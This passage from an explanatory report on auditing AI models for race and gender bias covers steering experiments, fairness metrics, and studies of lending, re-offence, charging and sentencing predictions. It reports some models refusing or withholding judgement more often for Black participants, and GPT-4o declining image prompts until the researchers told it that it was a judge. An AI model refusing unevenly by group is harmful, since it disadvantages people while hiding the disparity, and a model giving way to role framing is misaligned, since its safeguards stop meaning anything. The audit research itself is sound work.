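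When the prompt contained no signal of race, GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown", but Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 inferred that nearly all users were White. If a model's decisions follow that default, deleting race may lead it to treat everyone as White, so the auditor should not assume that the excluded run shows how it treats a person of no particular race.

### Changing the signal inside the model

With an open model, an auditor can alter the numbers that the model computes from a file instead of altering the file. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which revises a long list of numbers called a state. Tripathy and Buckmann examined the state at the last word of the prompt, just before the decision, in the 48 layers of Gemma 3 12B. At each layer they calculated

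μ = average of (h_Black − h_White)

where h_Black and h_White are the states for the two versions of a mortgage application, and the average covers all 1,500 pairs. The length of μ grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Even at its longest, μ was only about 1% of the size of a typical state.

To find out whether this difference could affect decisions, they added it back in, a technique called steering:

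h̃ = h + d × α × μ

Here h is the original state and h̃ the altered one. Setting d to +1 pushes the state towards the Black names, and setting it to −1 pushes it towards the White names. The strength of the push is α, and when α is 1, the push equals the average difference that the names alone make. Tripathy and Buckmann used strengths from 5 to 40. The push towards the Black names that turned nearly all the White-name approvals into denials used a strength of 40 in the middle layers, 18 to 24.

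The effect was asymmetric. Pushing approved Black-name applications towards the White names changed few decisions, and so did pushing denied applications in either direction. Tripathy and Buckmann see this as a hidden bias with a direction, but most of the pattern would follow if the Black direction made approval less likely and the White direction made it more likely. Approved applications would then stay approved when pushed towards White names, and denied applications would stay denied when pushed towards Black names. The only unexpected result is that few denied Black-name applications gained approval when pushed towards White names. Credit scores in the test went down to the 300s, so many of those applications may have been too far from approval for any push to help.

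Qwen2.5 14B also showed no gap in its ordinary decisions, but steering was most effective on applications with Black names, the reverse of the result for Gemma. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering disrupted the output so much that the two permitted answers together had less than half of the probability.

As a placebo test, the researchers steered with the smaller differences between names from the same racial group. This changed far fewer decisions, which rules out the idea that any two names would produce the same result. The test does not fully separate the effect of the direction from the effect of its size, because a smaller μ also gives a weaker push at the same α. A stricter placebo would scale up the same-group difference until both pushes were equally strong.

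The main objection to strong steering is that it creates states that never occur in use. At a strength of 40, the push is forty times the average effect of changing the name and roughly 40% of the size of the state, which no real applicant's name would produce. The experiment shows that Gemma's decisions can depend on this direction, but in the 1,500 ordinary pairs they hardly did. Tripathy and Buckmann argue that regulators should require both kinds of test, because a change to the prompt or the model could cause the hidden difference to affect decisions. That possibility is a reason to repeat the paired test after every such change, but it is not evidence that the tested system discriminates.

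### Steering within the normal range

Cyberey and colleagues designed their method, published in January 2026, to avoid extreme pushes. They first found a direction for gender from sentences that express gender stereotypes, and a direction for race mainly from texts in African American and standard English. They then altered the state as follows:

h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

In this formula, v is the direction for gender or race, v̂ is the same direction with a length of 1, and ρ measures how far the original state lies in that direction. Subtracting ρv̂ brings each file to a neutral point. The researchers then vary the strength λ from −1 to 1, a range they scaled to match how strongly the concept registers in ordinary sentences. The model's sensitivity is the slope of its answers against λ, which would be near zero for a model that ignores gender.

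The researchers applied this to the 1,000 German credit profiles, asking each model whether the applicant was a good or bad risk. They set the gender themselves, so the dataset's unreliable gender column did not matter. The table compares steering with two paired tests. Its figures are in percentage points, and negative ones mean that the model was less likely to rate women a bad risk than men.

| Model | Stating the gender | Strongly gendered names | Steering |
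|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

The steering figures are slopes, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. An auditor who changed only the word "female" to "male" would have found almost no effect in Llama, but names used almost exclusively by one gender produced a gap of more than 4 points. In Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance, changing the stated gender had an effect in the wrong direction. The test with names confirmed that the effect found by steering could occur with a real file. However, the names may have conveyed more than gender, because adding them had a larger effect than steering on how much the models relied on other facts, such as credit history.

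The evidence on race is weaker. In the hypothetical trials, steering towards the Black end of the scale raised conviction rates in all four models, by 2 to 20 points, whereas stating that the speaker was Black had lowered them. The steering effect was largest in Saul-7B, at 19.7 points, but it was only 4.6 points when the researchers used a second race direction derived from other texts. They suggest that the gap arose because the two directions came from different layers and had different scales. A direction based largely on dialect may have captured informality or prestige as well as race.

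Both kinds of steering require access to the model's internal numbers, which developers of most leading commercial models do not provide. Steering also assumes that a single direction can represent gender or race, and it does not identify which words in a file trigger the effect. It may be most useful for suggesting further paired tests. With Llama, changing the gender label had almost no effect, but the steering result led the researchers to test names as well.

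## Measuring the gaps between groups

A paired test shows whether a name or dialect changes the model's prediction when files are otherwise identical. Real applicants also differ in income, debts and other ways, so an auditor also has to compare the model's results across groups using their actual files. Auditors can make this comparison in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same decisions.

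The table below covers an invented lender with 1,000 applicants from two groups. In this example, the auditor knows who would have repaid, including people the model turned down. Real loan records do not show whether people who were turned down would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Would repay | 480 | 280 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 420 | 210 |
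| Would not repay | 120 | 120 |
| Would not repay, but the model approves | 30 | 30 |
| All approvals | 450 | 240 |

### Approval rates

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable decision:

selection rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g)

Here Ŷ = 1 means that the model predicts repayment and the lender approves, and G is the applicant's group. The approval rates are 450/600, or 75%, for group A and 240/400, or 60%, for group B. The statistical parity difference is the gap between these rates, 15 percentage points. The adverse impact ratio is B's rate divided by A's, or 0.80. Neither figure depends on who would have repaid, so an auditor can calculate both across all applicants.

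A different 1,000 applicants would have produced a somewhat different gap. The usual 95% interval is

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/600 + 0.60 × 0.40/400) = 0.15 ± 0.059

or about 9 to 21 points. For the ratio, the interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.88.

The difference and the ratio can give very different impressions of the gap when nearly everyone gets the same decision. Suppose a model recommends charges for 2% of one group and 4% of another. The favourable decision is to bring no charge, so the adverse impact ratio is 96/98, or 0.98, even though the model recommends charges twice as often for the second group.

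### Errors that harm the person

Approval rates make no distinction between applicants who would repay and applicants who would not. The equal opportunity gap looks only at those who would (Y = 1):

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The model approves 420 of 480 creditworthy applicants in group A (87.5%) and 210 of 280 in group B (75%), a gap of 12.5 points. It turns down 12.5% of A's creditworthy applicants and 25% of B's. This measure suits lending because the main harm there is refusing someone who would have repaid.

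The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model predicts to have it, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g). In this example, a false positive is a loan to someone who will not repay. The rate is 30/120, or 25%, in both groups, so the false positive rate ratio is 1.

In a criminal case, a positive prediction harms the person. Suppose the same figures described 1,000 arrests, with approval standing for release without charge and applicants who would repay standing for people whom the evidence does not justify charging. The model wrongly predicts a charge for 60 of 480 such people in group A (12.5%) and 70 of 280 in group B (25%), so the false positive rate ratio is now 2.

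Only the choice of which prediction counts as positive changed; the decisions stayed the same. Fairness software usually leaves that choice to the user, so an auditor should first write down which error is harmful, such as "charges someone without enough evidence". The opposite error, releasing someone when there is enough evidence to charge them, also matters to victims. In this example, it is equally common in both groups.

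### Calibration within groups

Many models give a probability as well as a yes or no. The probabilities are calibrated within groups if

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

for every score s and every group g. Of the applicants to whom the model gives an 80% chance of repaying, 80% should repay in each group.

Suppose the lender's model gives everyone it approves a 91% chance of repaying and everyone it rejects a 42% chance. Both scores are right across all applicants, since 630 of the 690 approved applicants would repay and so would 130 of the 310 rejected ones. But among approved applicants, 93.3% of group A and 87.5% of group B would repay, so the 91% score is slightly too low for group A and too high for group B.

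Calibration matters most when someone acts on the number itself, for example by setting an interest rate or reading a defendant's risk score. In the personal loan study by Coots and colleagues, the conventional model was miscalibrated because it overestimated women's risk.

A calibrated score can still be useless or unfair. If 80% of group A and 70% of group B repay their loans, a lender could ignore each applicant's file and give everyone in A a score of 80% and everyone in B a score of 70%. These scores would be perfectly calibrated, but a cutoff of 75% would approve everyone in A and no one in B.

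### The four-fifths threshold

Auditors often compare the adverse impact ratio with 0.80, a threshold from hiring guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to the EEOC (2024), the federal regulator of job discrimination, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and a higher rate generally does not.

The invented lender's ratio is exactly 0.80, so it is not below the threshold, even though the model turns down creditworthy members of group B twice as often as those of group A. One fewer approval in B would lower the ratio to 0.797. If the model instead approved 30 fewer people in B who would repay and 30 more who would not, the ratio would stay at 0.80 because B would still have 240 approvals, but the equal opportunity gap would grow from 12.5 to 23 percentage points.

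Under the guidelines, a difference too small to breach the threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The lender's gap is statistically significant, so a ratio of 0.80 would not by itself rule out adverse impact.

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that AI researchers have turned this one part of discrimination law into a general fairness metric and built it into popular software. A toolkit's "disparate impact: pass" label is not a legal finding, especially for loans or criminal charges, which the hiring guidelines behind the rule do not cover.

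The rule may soon lose its official standing even in employment. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of June 9, calls the guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results without regard to likely intent and so push employers towards decisions based on race. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the final rescission is planned for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and notes that disparate impact liability would remain in the employment statute.

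### Why the measures conflict

A group's base rate is the share of its members who merit the favourable decision. In the example, the base rate is 80% for group A and 70% for group B, if the repayment labels are accurate. A model that made no errors in either group would approve exactly the people who merit approval, so its approval rates would differ by 10 percentage points.

An approval rate depends on the base rate b, the approval rate among people who would repay (TPR, for true positive rate) and the approval rate among people who would not (FPR, for false positive rate):

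selection rate = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

This formula splits the lender's 15-point gap into two parts. If the model approved creditworthy people in group B as often as those in group A, B's approval rate would be 0.7 × 0.875 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 68.75%. The gap would then be 6.25 points, all from the difference in base rates. The other 8.75 points come from the model's lower approval rate for creditworthy people in B.

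Even that improved model would fail another test. It would approve 245 creditworthy applicants in B and 30 others, so 89.1% of B's borrowers would repay, compared with 93.3% of A's. The share of borrowers who repay is

b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

If both groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, the share of approved applicants who repay must differ between them, unless the model never approves anyone who would default. Better data cannot remove this conflict. Equal approval rates would create another problem, because approving 75% of group B means making 300 loans when only 280 people in the group would repay.

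The lender's original decisions therefore support two opposite complaints. Creditworthy members of B can say that the model is too strict with them, since it rejects them twice as often as creditworthy members of A. The lender can say that the model is too lenient towards B, since 12.5% of B's borrowers default, compared with 6.7% of A's.

Two measures of the gap between groups have given opposite results for the same language model. In the tests by Azime and colleagues, one instruction-tuned Gemma model approved women in the American data 4 percentage points more often than men overall, but 13 points less often among applicants with a favourable label. The test set was probably too small for either figure to be strong evidence about Gemma, but an auditor who chose the measure after seeing the results could have reported a bias in either direction.

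The auditor should choose the main measure before seeing any results. This will usually be the equal opportunity gap for loan approvals and the false positive rate ratio for charges. In a disparate impact case, it is the difference in selection rates. If the outcome labels are missing or biased, selection rates may be the only measure the auditor can trust.

### The effect of removal

None of these figures shows what deleting race and gender achieved. For that, the auditor calculates the same gap in both runs:

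effect of removal = gap in the included run − gap in the excluded run

Both runs must use the same cases. Suppose the worked example describes the included run. In the excluded run, 10 members of group A lose their approval and 4 gain one, while 6 members of group B lose theirs and 18 gain one. The approval rates become 74% and 63%, so the gap falls from 15 points to 11. The effect of removal is this reduction of 4 points, and it would be negative if the gap had widened.

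The interval has to account for the fact that both runs scored the same 1,000 applicants, 962 of whom got the same decision both times. A 95% interval based on each person's change runs from about 1 to 7 points. If the auditor treated the runs as two separate groups of 1,000, the interval would run from about −4 to 12 points, and the deletion would seem to have had no clear effect.

That interval accounts for chance in which people applied, but not for variation in the model's output between identical runs. To measure that variation, the auditor needs the gaps from several identical runs. If those gaps differ by no more than 1 point, a 4-point change after deleting race and gender is larger than the variation between runs. If they differ by as much as 5 points, the change could come from that variation alone, and the auditor should average several runs of each version before comparing them.

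An effect near zero does not clear the model, because the rest of the file may reveal race and gender just as well.

### Several possible charges

A charge is rarely a simple yes or no. A model might choose between no charge, a misdemeanour and a felony. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, extend two of the measures to such cases. For each outcome c and group g, they compare the group with everyone:

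d(c, g) = |P(Ŷ = c | G = g) − P(Ŷ = c)|

They then report the average and largest values of d across the outcomes. Their version of equal opportunity replaces the two probabilities with true positive rates. For the felony outcome, the true positive rate is how often the model predicts a felony charge for people whose correct outcome is a felony charge. They leave out any outcome that nobody in the data has, because its rate would be undefined.

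Suppose a model makes these predictions for 600 people in group A and 400 in group B:

| Predicted outcome | Group A | Group B | Everyone | d for group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Misdemeanour | 30% | 20% | 26% | 6 |
| Felony | 20% | 30% | 24% | 6 |

Under the new measure, the gap for group B averages 4 points and reaches a maximum of 6. An audit that counted only whether the model predicted any charge would find no gap.

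But this measure understates the direct 10-point gap in felony predictions, because "everyone" includes group B. It also doesn't show the direction of the gap. The scores would be the same if the model predicted 6 points fewer felonies and 6 points more misdemeanours for B than for everyone. An audit of charges should therefore also report, for each group, how often the model predicts a more serious charge than the evidence supports.

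### An audit of housing placements

Lee and colleagues applied their formulas to homeless people's chances of finding housing. A nonprofit organisation kept records on 471 people whom its outreach workers met at least monthly from 2019 to 2021. The task was to predict which of four outcomes was the best each person reached by 2021, ranging from still living on the street to permanent supportive housing. The records included race and gender. Some versions of the prompt also contained a language model's summary of the outreach workers' notes, from which the organisation had removed names and most locations.

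The team tested two sizes of Meta's Llama and a random forest, a conventional model that combines many decision trees. These are the results for the larger Llama model and the random forest, with the equal opportunity gaps in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no training on the task | 23.2% | 1.2 | 11.2 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 7.1 | 20.9 |
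| Llama, fine-tuned, with summaries | 68.6% | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| Llama, fine-tuned, with summaries and a cue to the best predictor | 68.6% | 6.0 | 47.0 |
| Random forest | 61.2% | 7.1 | 17.4 |

The untrained model had the smallest average gap, but it was less accurate than choosing one of the four levels at random. Fine-tuning made it far more accurate but widened the gaps, mostly because it identified women's outcomes less well than men's. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the data, which had about four men for every woman. Adding summaries seemed to reverse the widening, but emphasizing the best single predictor, the person's highest placement before 2019, widened the gaps again.

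These changes are too uncertain to guide a choice between models. The team tested on 15% of the records, or about 71 people, of whom perhaps 14 were women. That is an average of three or four women for each of the four outcomes, so one changed prediction could move the women's rate for an outcome by 25 points or more, and the 47-point gap may depend on one or two people.

The team also ran versions with and without the protected attributes, and neither was consistently more accurate or fairer. This is one of the few direct comparisons of its kind on real cases, but the team reports it only in a footnote, without figures. There were so few test cases that removing the attributes could have had a substantial effect that the team could not detect.

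### Small and overlapping groups

Splitting people by both race and gender makes the groups smaller and the estimated gaps less certain. If the invented lender had the same approval rates but a tenth as many applicants, 60 in one group and 40 in the other, the 95% interval for the 15-point gap would run from about −4 to 34 points. Measuring the equal opportunity gap requires even more applicants, because only creditworthy ones count towards it.

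Yet looking at race and gender separately can hide the largest gap. Suppose the lender's approvals divide like this:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 255 of 300 (85%) | 195 of 300 (65%) | 450 of 600 (75%) |
| Group B | 90 of 200 (45%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Both groups | 345 of 500 (69%) | 345 of 500 (69%) | 690 of 1,000 (69%) |

The model approves women and men at the same rate, but it approves women in group B barely half as often as women in group A.

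Testing every pair of groups produces false alarms. Four racial groups and two genders make eight groups, or 28 pairs to compare. Even if the model treated all eight groups alike, on average one or two of the gaps would be significant at the 5% level. The auditor can name the most important comparisons in advance and require stronger evidence for the rest.

When numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. A lender could likewise pool several months of decisions, as long as the model, prompt and settings stayed the same.

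### Refusals left out of the count

Some language models decline to judge certain people, and an auditor who drops those cases can hide a gap. In the worked example, the model does not approve 160 members of group B. Suppose it denied 80 of them and refused to answer about the other 80, but answered about everyone in group A. Dropping the refusals would raise B's approval rate from 60% (240/400) to 75% (240/320), the same as A's, even though the 80 people dropped would have no loan.

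Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, measured a similar effect in a game about trust. The model had to work out which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Another participant also drew a chip and reported its colour, and the model rated the reliability of that report from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant it carried no information. The researchers ran 6,600 sessions on ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, changing only the participant's description between versions.

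OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, set to reason at length, answered exactly 0.5 for 46% of the participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When it gave any other answer, it trusted the Black participants slightly more, at 0.85 compared with 0.81. Arnold and colleagues combine the two results in one formula:

average trust = d − π × (d − 0.5)

Here π is the share of sessions in which the model declined to assess the participant, and d is its average trust in the participants it did assess. The result is about 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white ones, while the true reliability was 0.8 for everyone. Leaving out the sessions with 0.5 would have turned a clear disadvantage for Black participants into a small advantage.

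The pattern varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5 never declined. GPT-5.6 Terra, a larger OpenAI model, declined white participants more often than Black ones at low reasoning effort (47% versus 35%). Claude Fable 5.1 blocked the request outright for 66% of Black participants and 41% of white ones.

Well-meant instructions made Luna refuse more often. At low reasoning effort, a warning that reports are not always accurate raised its refusal rate from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants. An instruction to treat the description as irrelevant led it to refuse for 63% to 93% of participants in each group, including those with no description. Auditors should recount refusals after adding a fairness instruction to a prompt.

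A game with urns is very different from a decision about a loan or a charge, and an answer of 0.5 is not quite a refusal. But if mentioning race triggers refusals, the run that includes race will lose people whom the run without it keeps, and the measured effect of removing race will be based on two different sets of applicants. To prevent this, the auditor can record approvals, denials and refusals separately and keep everyone in the denominator. A refusal then counts as whatever would happen to the applicant in practice, such as a denial or a wait for a human decision.

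### Estimated race and gender

All these measures require the auditor to know each person's group. When a lender has to estimate race, the standard surname-and-address method multiplies the two kinds of evidence:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 40% to group A, and that 3% of B's members live in the applicant's neighbourhood, compared with 1% of A's. The odds that she belongs to B are 0.6 × 0.03 to 0.4 × 0.01, or 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 82%. The auditor can then assign her to B or count her as 0.82 of a member of B.

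The method has little to go on when both groups share the surname and live in the same places. A surname acquired by marriage can also point to the wrong group. Wang and colleagues warn that weak estimates of group membership can make bias look either smaller or larger than it is. The worked example shows how. Suppose the estimates put 60 members of group A into B, and 80 members of B into A:

| Labels | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap in points |
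|---|---|---|---|
| True | 75.0% | 60.0% | 15.0 |
| Wrong at random | 73.1% | 62.4% | 10.7 |
| Wrong in a way that follows neighbourhood | 79.4% | 52.1% | 27.2 |

If errors in assigning people to groups are unrelated to who gets a loan, they mix the groups together and narrow the estimated gap, raising the adverse impact ratio from 0.80 to 0.85. In the last row, the 80 members of B misclassified as A live in richer neighbourhoods where most people belong to A, and the model approves 72 of them. The 60 members of A misclassified as B live in poorer neighbourhoods where most people belong to B, and the model approves 30. These errors make the estimated gap nearly twice the true one.

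The second pattern is a particular concern with language models, because the model may read the same surname and address that the auditor uses to estimate each person's group. If the model marks down people whose details suggest group B, the estimated gap will mostly reflect how it treats those people, and the auditor will count members of B with less typical names as members of A.

The best check is a sample of applicants who have stated their own race, where the law allows the lender to collect it. The auditor can use this sample to calculate how often the estimates are wrong, separately for approved and rejected applicants, and correct the gap for the whole file. A language model may estimate race more accurately, as in Dasanaike's test. But an auditor should not use race labels from the model under audit, because the associations that led it to misjudge an applicant's race could also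 have affected its loan decision.

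## Criminal justice predictions without race and gender

Suppose police arrest a 19-year-old man for taking a jacket from a shop. A prosecutor decides whether the report supports a charge, and whether that charge should be theft or robbery. A judge considering bail may want to know how likely he is to offend again. If a court convicts him, a judge must choose a sentence. A language model could answer each of these questions. The right charge depends on what happened in the shop. Whether the re-offence prediction was correct depends on what he does later, but no later event can show whether the sentence was right.

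Researchers have published figures on language models' re-offence predictions with and without the person's race. There is little evidence on charging. The closest study varied the suspect's race but describes a test without race and gender in only one sentence. The most detailed sentencing study below varied gender and birthplace but never withheld them. None of these tests isolates the effect of withholding gender alone.

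### Conventional models without race

Developers left race out of crime predictions well before language models could make them. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (Johndrow and Lum, 2017) cites a 2015 re-offence model intended for sentencing, whose developers excluded race because "we do not want to punish people longer because of their race". Johndrow and Lum tested this approach on ProPublica's records from Broward County by training a random forest to predict re-arrest within two years, using sex, age, the number of prior adult offences and three counts of juvenile charges.

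The model was not given defendants' race, and its accuracy was 67% or 68% for every group, but its errors differed between groups. Among people with no new arrest, it wrongly predicted one for 24% of Black defendants, 13% of white defendants and 12% of Hispanic defendants. The rate for Black defendants was about 1.8 times the rate for white defendants, close to the ratio for the COMPAS score.

All six details were statistically associated with race, and the evidence was strongest for the number of prior offences. The study did not test how accurately the six together predict a defendant's race, so it does not show that a criminal record reveals race. But an association is enough to produce unequal errors. Johndrow and Lum cite research estimating that Black and white Americans use drugs at roughly the same rate, while police arrest Black users several times as often. A model that relies on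 prior offences will carry that difference into its predictions.

Johndrow and Lum then adjusted the six details so that they no longer differed by race. Roughly, a defendant with a typical number of prior offences for his own group received the number that was typical of all defendants. This changed the false positive rates considerably:

| | Race left out | Race left out and details adjusted |
|---|---|---|
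| Black defendants | 24% | 18% |
| White defendants | 13% | 22% |
| Hispanic defendants | 12% | 19% |

The adjustment reduced predictive power only slightly, with the AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.71, but white defendants now had the highest false positive rate. Whether that is unfair to them depends on how much one trusts the re-arrest record. Johndrow and Lum think the record is biased and that, without better evidence, the reasonable assumption is that all groups re-offend at the same rate. Someone who thinks part of the recorded difference between groups is real would conclude that the adjusted model overestimates the risk for some white defendants.

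Khan and colleagues found that their Newark model hardly relied on race or age, which seems to suggest the opposite. They based this on attention weights, numbers that a model learns for how much each input should count towards a prediction. But they did not train a version without race, so the study cannot show what removing it would do.

The weights may also be a poor guide to which details help predict the charge. In the Newark data, 16.9% of cases involving people aged 20 or under led to a charge at the most serious level, compared with 2.8% for people over 50, so age should have been a useful predictor. If age got little weight because other details, such as the number of earlier bookings, carried much the same information, race could have got little weight for the same reason.

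### COMPAS cases with race stated and left out

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, contains the earliest direct comparison of language models' predictions with and without race. The researchers wanted an example of an unplanned harmful ability, and they wrote that language models should not be used to predict re-offending. Each prompt described a defendant from the ProPublica file by sex, age, current charge, prior convictions and juvenile record, then asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. A second version added the defendant's race and still included sex and age.

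These are the results for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets):

| | Accuracy | False positive rate ratio, Black to white |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, race stated | 63% | 2.21 |
| Language model, race left out | 63% | 1.5 |
| COMPAS | 66% | 1.92 |

Leaving race out reduced the racial disparity in wrong predictions without reducing accuracy. Among defendants who did not re-offend, the ratio of Black to white error rates moved more than halfway to 1, but Black defendants were still one and a half times as likely as white defendants to get a wrong prediction.

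A ratio says nothing about how common the errors are. With race stated, the model wrongly predicted re-offending for 30% of Black defendants and 12.6% of white defendants, while the rates for COMPAS were 45% and 24%. The language model had the worse ratio but raised fewer false alarms in both groups. Since its overall accuracy was lower, it must have missed more of the people who did re-offend. (Dividing 30 by 12.6 gives 2.38 instead of the published 2.21, a discrepancy that the paper leaves unexplained.)

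The gap also depended on model size. Accuracy improved as models grew, and starting at about 12 billion parameters, the false positive rate ratio rose too. Another measure, the ratio of accuracy for Black defendants to accuracy for white defendants, showed no clear trend. An auditor who tested only a small version of a model, or only its accuracy, could have missed the problem.

The Anthropic team warned that other fairness measures might give different results, that the arrest data contain errors and biases, and that a language model is hard to compare with a commercial product that uses 137 details about each defendant. They thought the model had probably picked up racial bias from the 50 solved examples in each prompt as well as from its general training text.

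The wording of the prompts came from an experiment by Dressel and Farid, who had asked paid online workers to make the same predictions. Leaving out race had no significant effect on the accuracy or fairness of the workers' answers.

### Re-offence predictions by later models

Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, gave descriptions of 1,000 of the same defendants to three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo. They included no example cases with answers, so any racial pattern had to come from the models or the descriptions. They ran each test three times, both with race in the descriptions and without it.

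In these tests, stating the defendant's race usually made predictions more accurate, but not for every group. Mistral's model became less accurate for Hispanic defendants, and GPT-4o improved for white and Hispanic defendants but not for Black ones. The best model almost matched COMPAS, but only when the prompt stated the defendant's race. A court that required prompts to omit race might therefore have had to accept a few more errors.

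The effect on bias was less clear than in the Anthropic study. Stating race sometimes increased bias for some groups, but with no consistent pattern. Mallari and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study, also without solved cases, in which leaving out protected attributes clearly narrowed the gaps. Mallari and colleagues measured how often each model predicted re-offending, whether or not the prediction was right, so their figures cannot be compared with the ratios of 1.5 and 2.21.

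All three models predicted re-offending too often. About 48% of the defendants were re-arrested, and the predictions of COMPAS and the online workers came close to that share. The models' predictions exceeded each group's re-arrest rate, by the most for Hispanic defendants, then white, then Black. But the models predicted re-offending almost 50% more often for Black defendants than for the other two groups. An auditor could therefore conclude that the models treated Hispanic defendants worst, by comparing predictions with each group's recorded re-arrests, or Black defendants worst, by comparing the predictions alone. If police arrest Black people more readily, comparing predictions with re-arrests understates the harm to them.

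Mallari and colleagues also attached photographs to the descriptions. Each showed a stranger from the defendant's demographic group. The models became more accurate, even though the photographs contained no real evidence about the defendants. The researchers think that adding any image changed how the models responded. An auditor should therefore keep attachments the same in both runs. A booking photo would also reveal the defendant's race even if it had been deleted from the text. GPT-4o refused to answer most of the prompts with photographs until the researchers told it that it was a judge. In the text-only tests, stating race raised the refusal rate by about one percentage point.

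These models are two years old, and the Anthropic models are older. The two studies suggest that leaving race out can reduce the gap in errors but doesn't reliably do so. They are poor evidence of how large the effect would be in any model a court might use now.

### Recommending a charge

By 2019, the Stanford team that built San Francisco's first redaction software was also working on a program to flag cases that prosecutors would probably drop, based on the office's past decisions, according to Axios' *A program to mask suspects' race for better charging decisions* (2019). The article warned that such a program could repeat past bias. Companies now sell language-model tools for similar work, including one advertised to prosecutors as providing "a first draft of potential charges".

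In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) tested what such a tool might recommend, using 20 real police reports on shoplifting and drug offences from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City. For each report, they made 15 versions that gave the suspect a typically Black man's name and 15 that gave him a typically white man's name. The versions also stated the suspect's race and gender. They also wrote a flawed copy of every report, with a problem such as an unconstitutional search or a negative drug test.

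GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already dated at publication, then wrote a legal memo on each version and scored how strongly the case favoured prosecution. The researchers used four prompts, a short and a detailed one each for a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. They repeated every request 30 times, which produced more than 140,000 memos.

Race made almost no difference to the scores. White suspects scored 0.3 to 0.45 points higher than Black suspects on a 100-point scale, depending on the statistical model, and there was at best weak evidence that the gap was not due to chance. The researchers estimate that they could have detected a gap of roughly 0.9 to 2.5 points, so race is unlikely to have a large effect on the scores for these reports.

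They add that leaving out race and gender also made no noticeable difference, but they give no figures. That result is hard to interpret. If the reports still included names, they still contained much of the information about race. Every suspect was a man, so the experiment could not compare the treatment of men and women. And where stating a different race barely changes the score, deleting race should barely change it either.

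The researchers did find that the model strongly tended to recommend prosecution for everyone. For nearly every report and prompt, average scores stayed above 50, the point at which the model favoured filing charges, even when the user was a defence lawyer. With the detailed defence prompt, minor and moderate legal flaws reduced the score by only four to six points. A severe flaw reduced it by 35, but with the short prosecutor's prompt even severely flawed cases stayed near the threshold. In one drug case, the model told a defence lawyer that charges were likely while acknowledging that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine.

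A model that predicts criminal charges can pass a test for racial bias and still add to racial inequality. Suppose police arrest 80 Black people and 40 white people, and the evidence is too weak to charge a quarter of the people in each group. A model that recommends charging everybody is wrong about 20 Black people and 10 white people. Its false positive rate is 100% in both groups, so it passes a test that compares the two rates by their ratio, which is 1. But twice as many Black people as white people face a charge they should not. Deleting race from the reports would not change these numbers.

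Pulvino and colleagues suggest that newer models may weigh legal problems better but may also be more sensitive to subtle signs of race, such as names. This is speculation, but anyone with a set of police reports could test it by repeating the experiment on a current model. The repeat would be more informative if it included women among the suspects and a fully redacted version of each report.

### Recommending a sentence

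In *Bias or Justice?*, Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025) wrote Polish indictments for the theft of a smartphone from a shopping centre. They changed one personal detail at a time and asked three open models (Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 9B) for a verdict. Each part of the study used 50 to 100 indictments.

All three models gave men longer average sentences than women, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Mixtral had the largest difference, with averages of 8.9 months for men and 6.6 for women. Llama also gave men longer suspended sentences (23.4 months versus 20.9, p = 0.012). This is only modest evidence of bias because it was one of six comparisons by gender.

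Some differences by birthplace were the opposite of what one might expect. Gemma gave women born in Warsaw an average of 4.5 months, compared with 2.4 months for women born in Middle Eastern or African cities. The published birthplace figures for Mixtral are probably a copying error and best ignored, because they are almost identical to Llama's and conflict with Mixtral's results in the gender test.

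The variation between near-identical cases was more striking than any gap between groups. The sentences Mixtral predicted for men ranged from zero to 40 months, although the indictments differed only in the defendant's name. With that much variation, a defendant's predicted sentence may depend more on chance than on gender.

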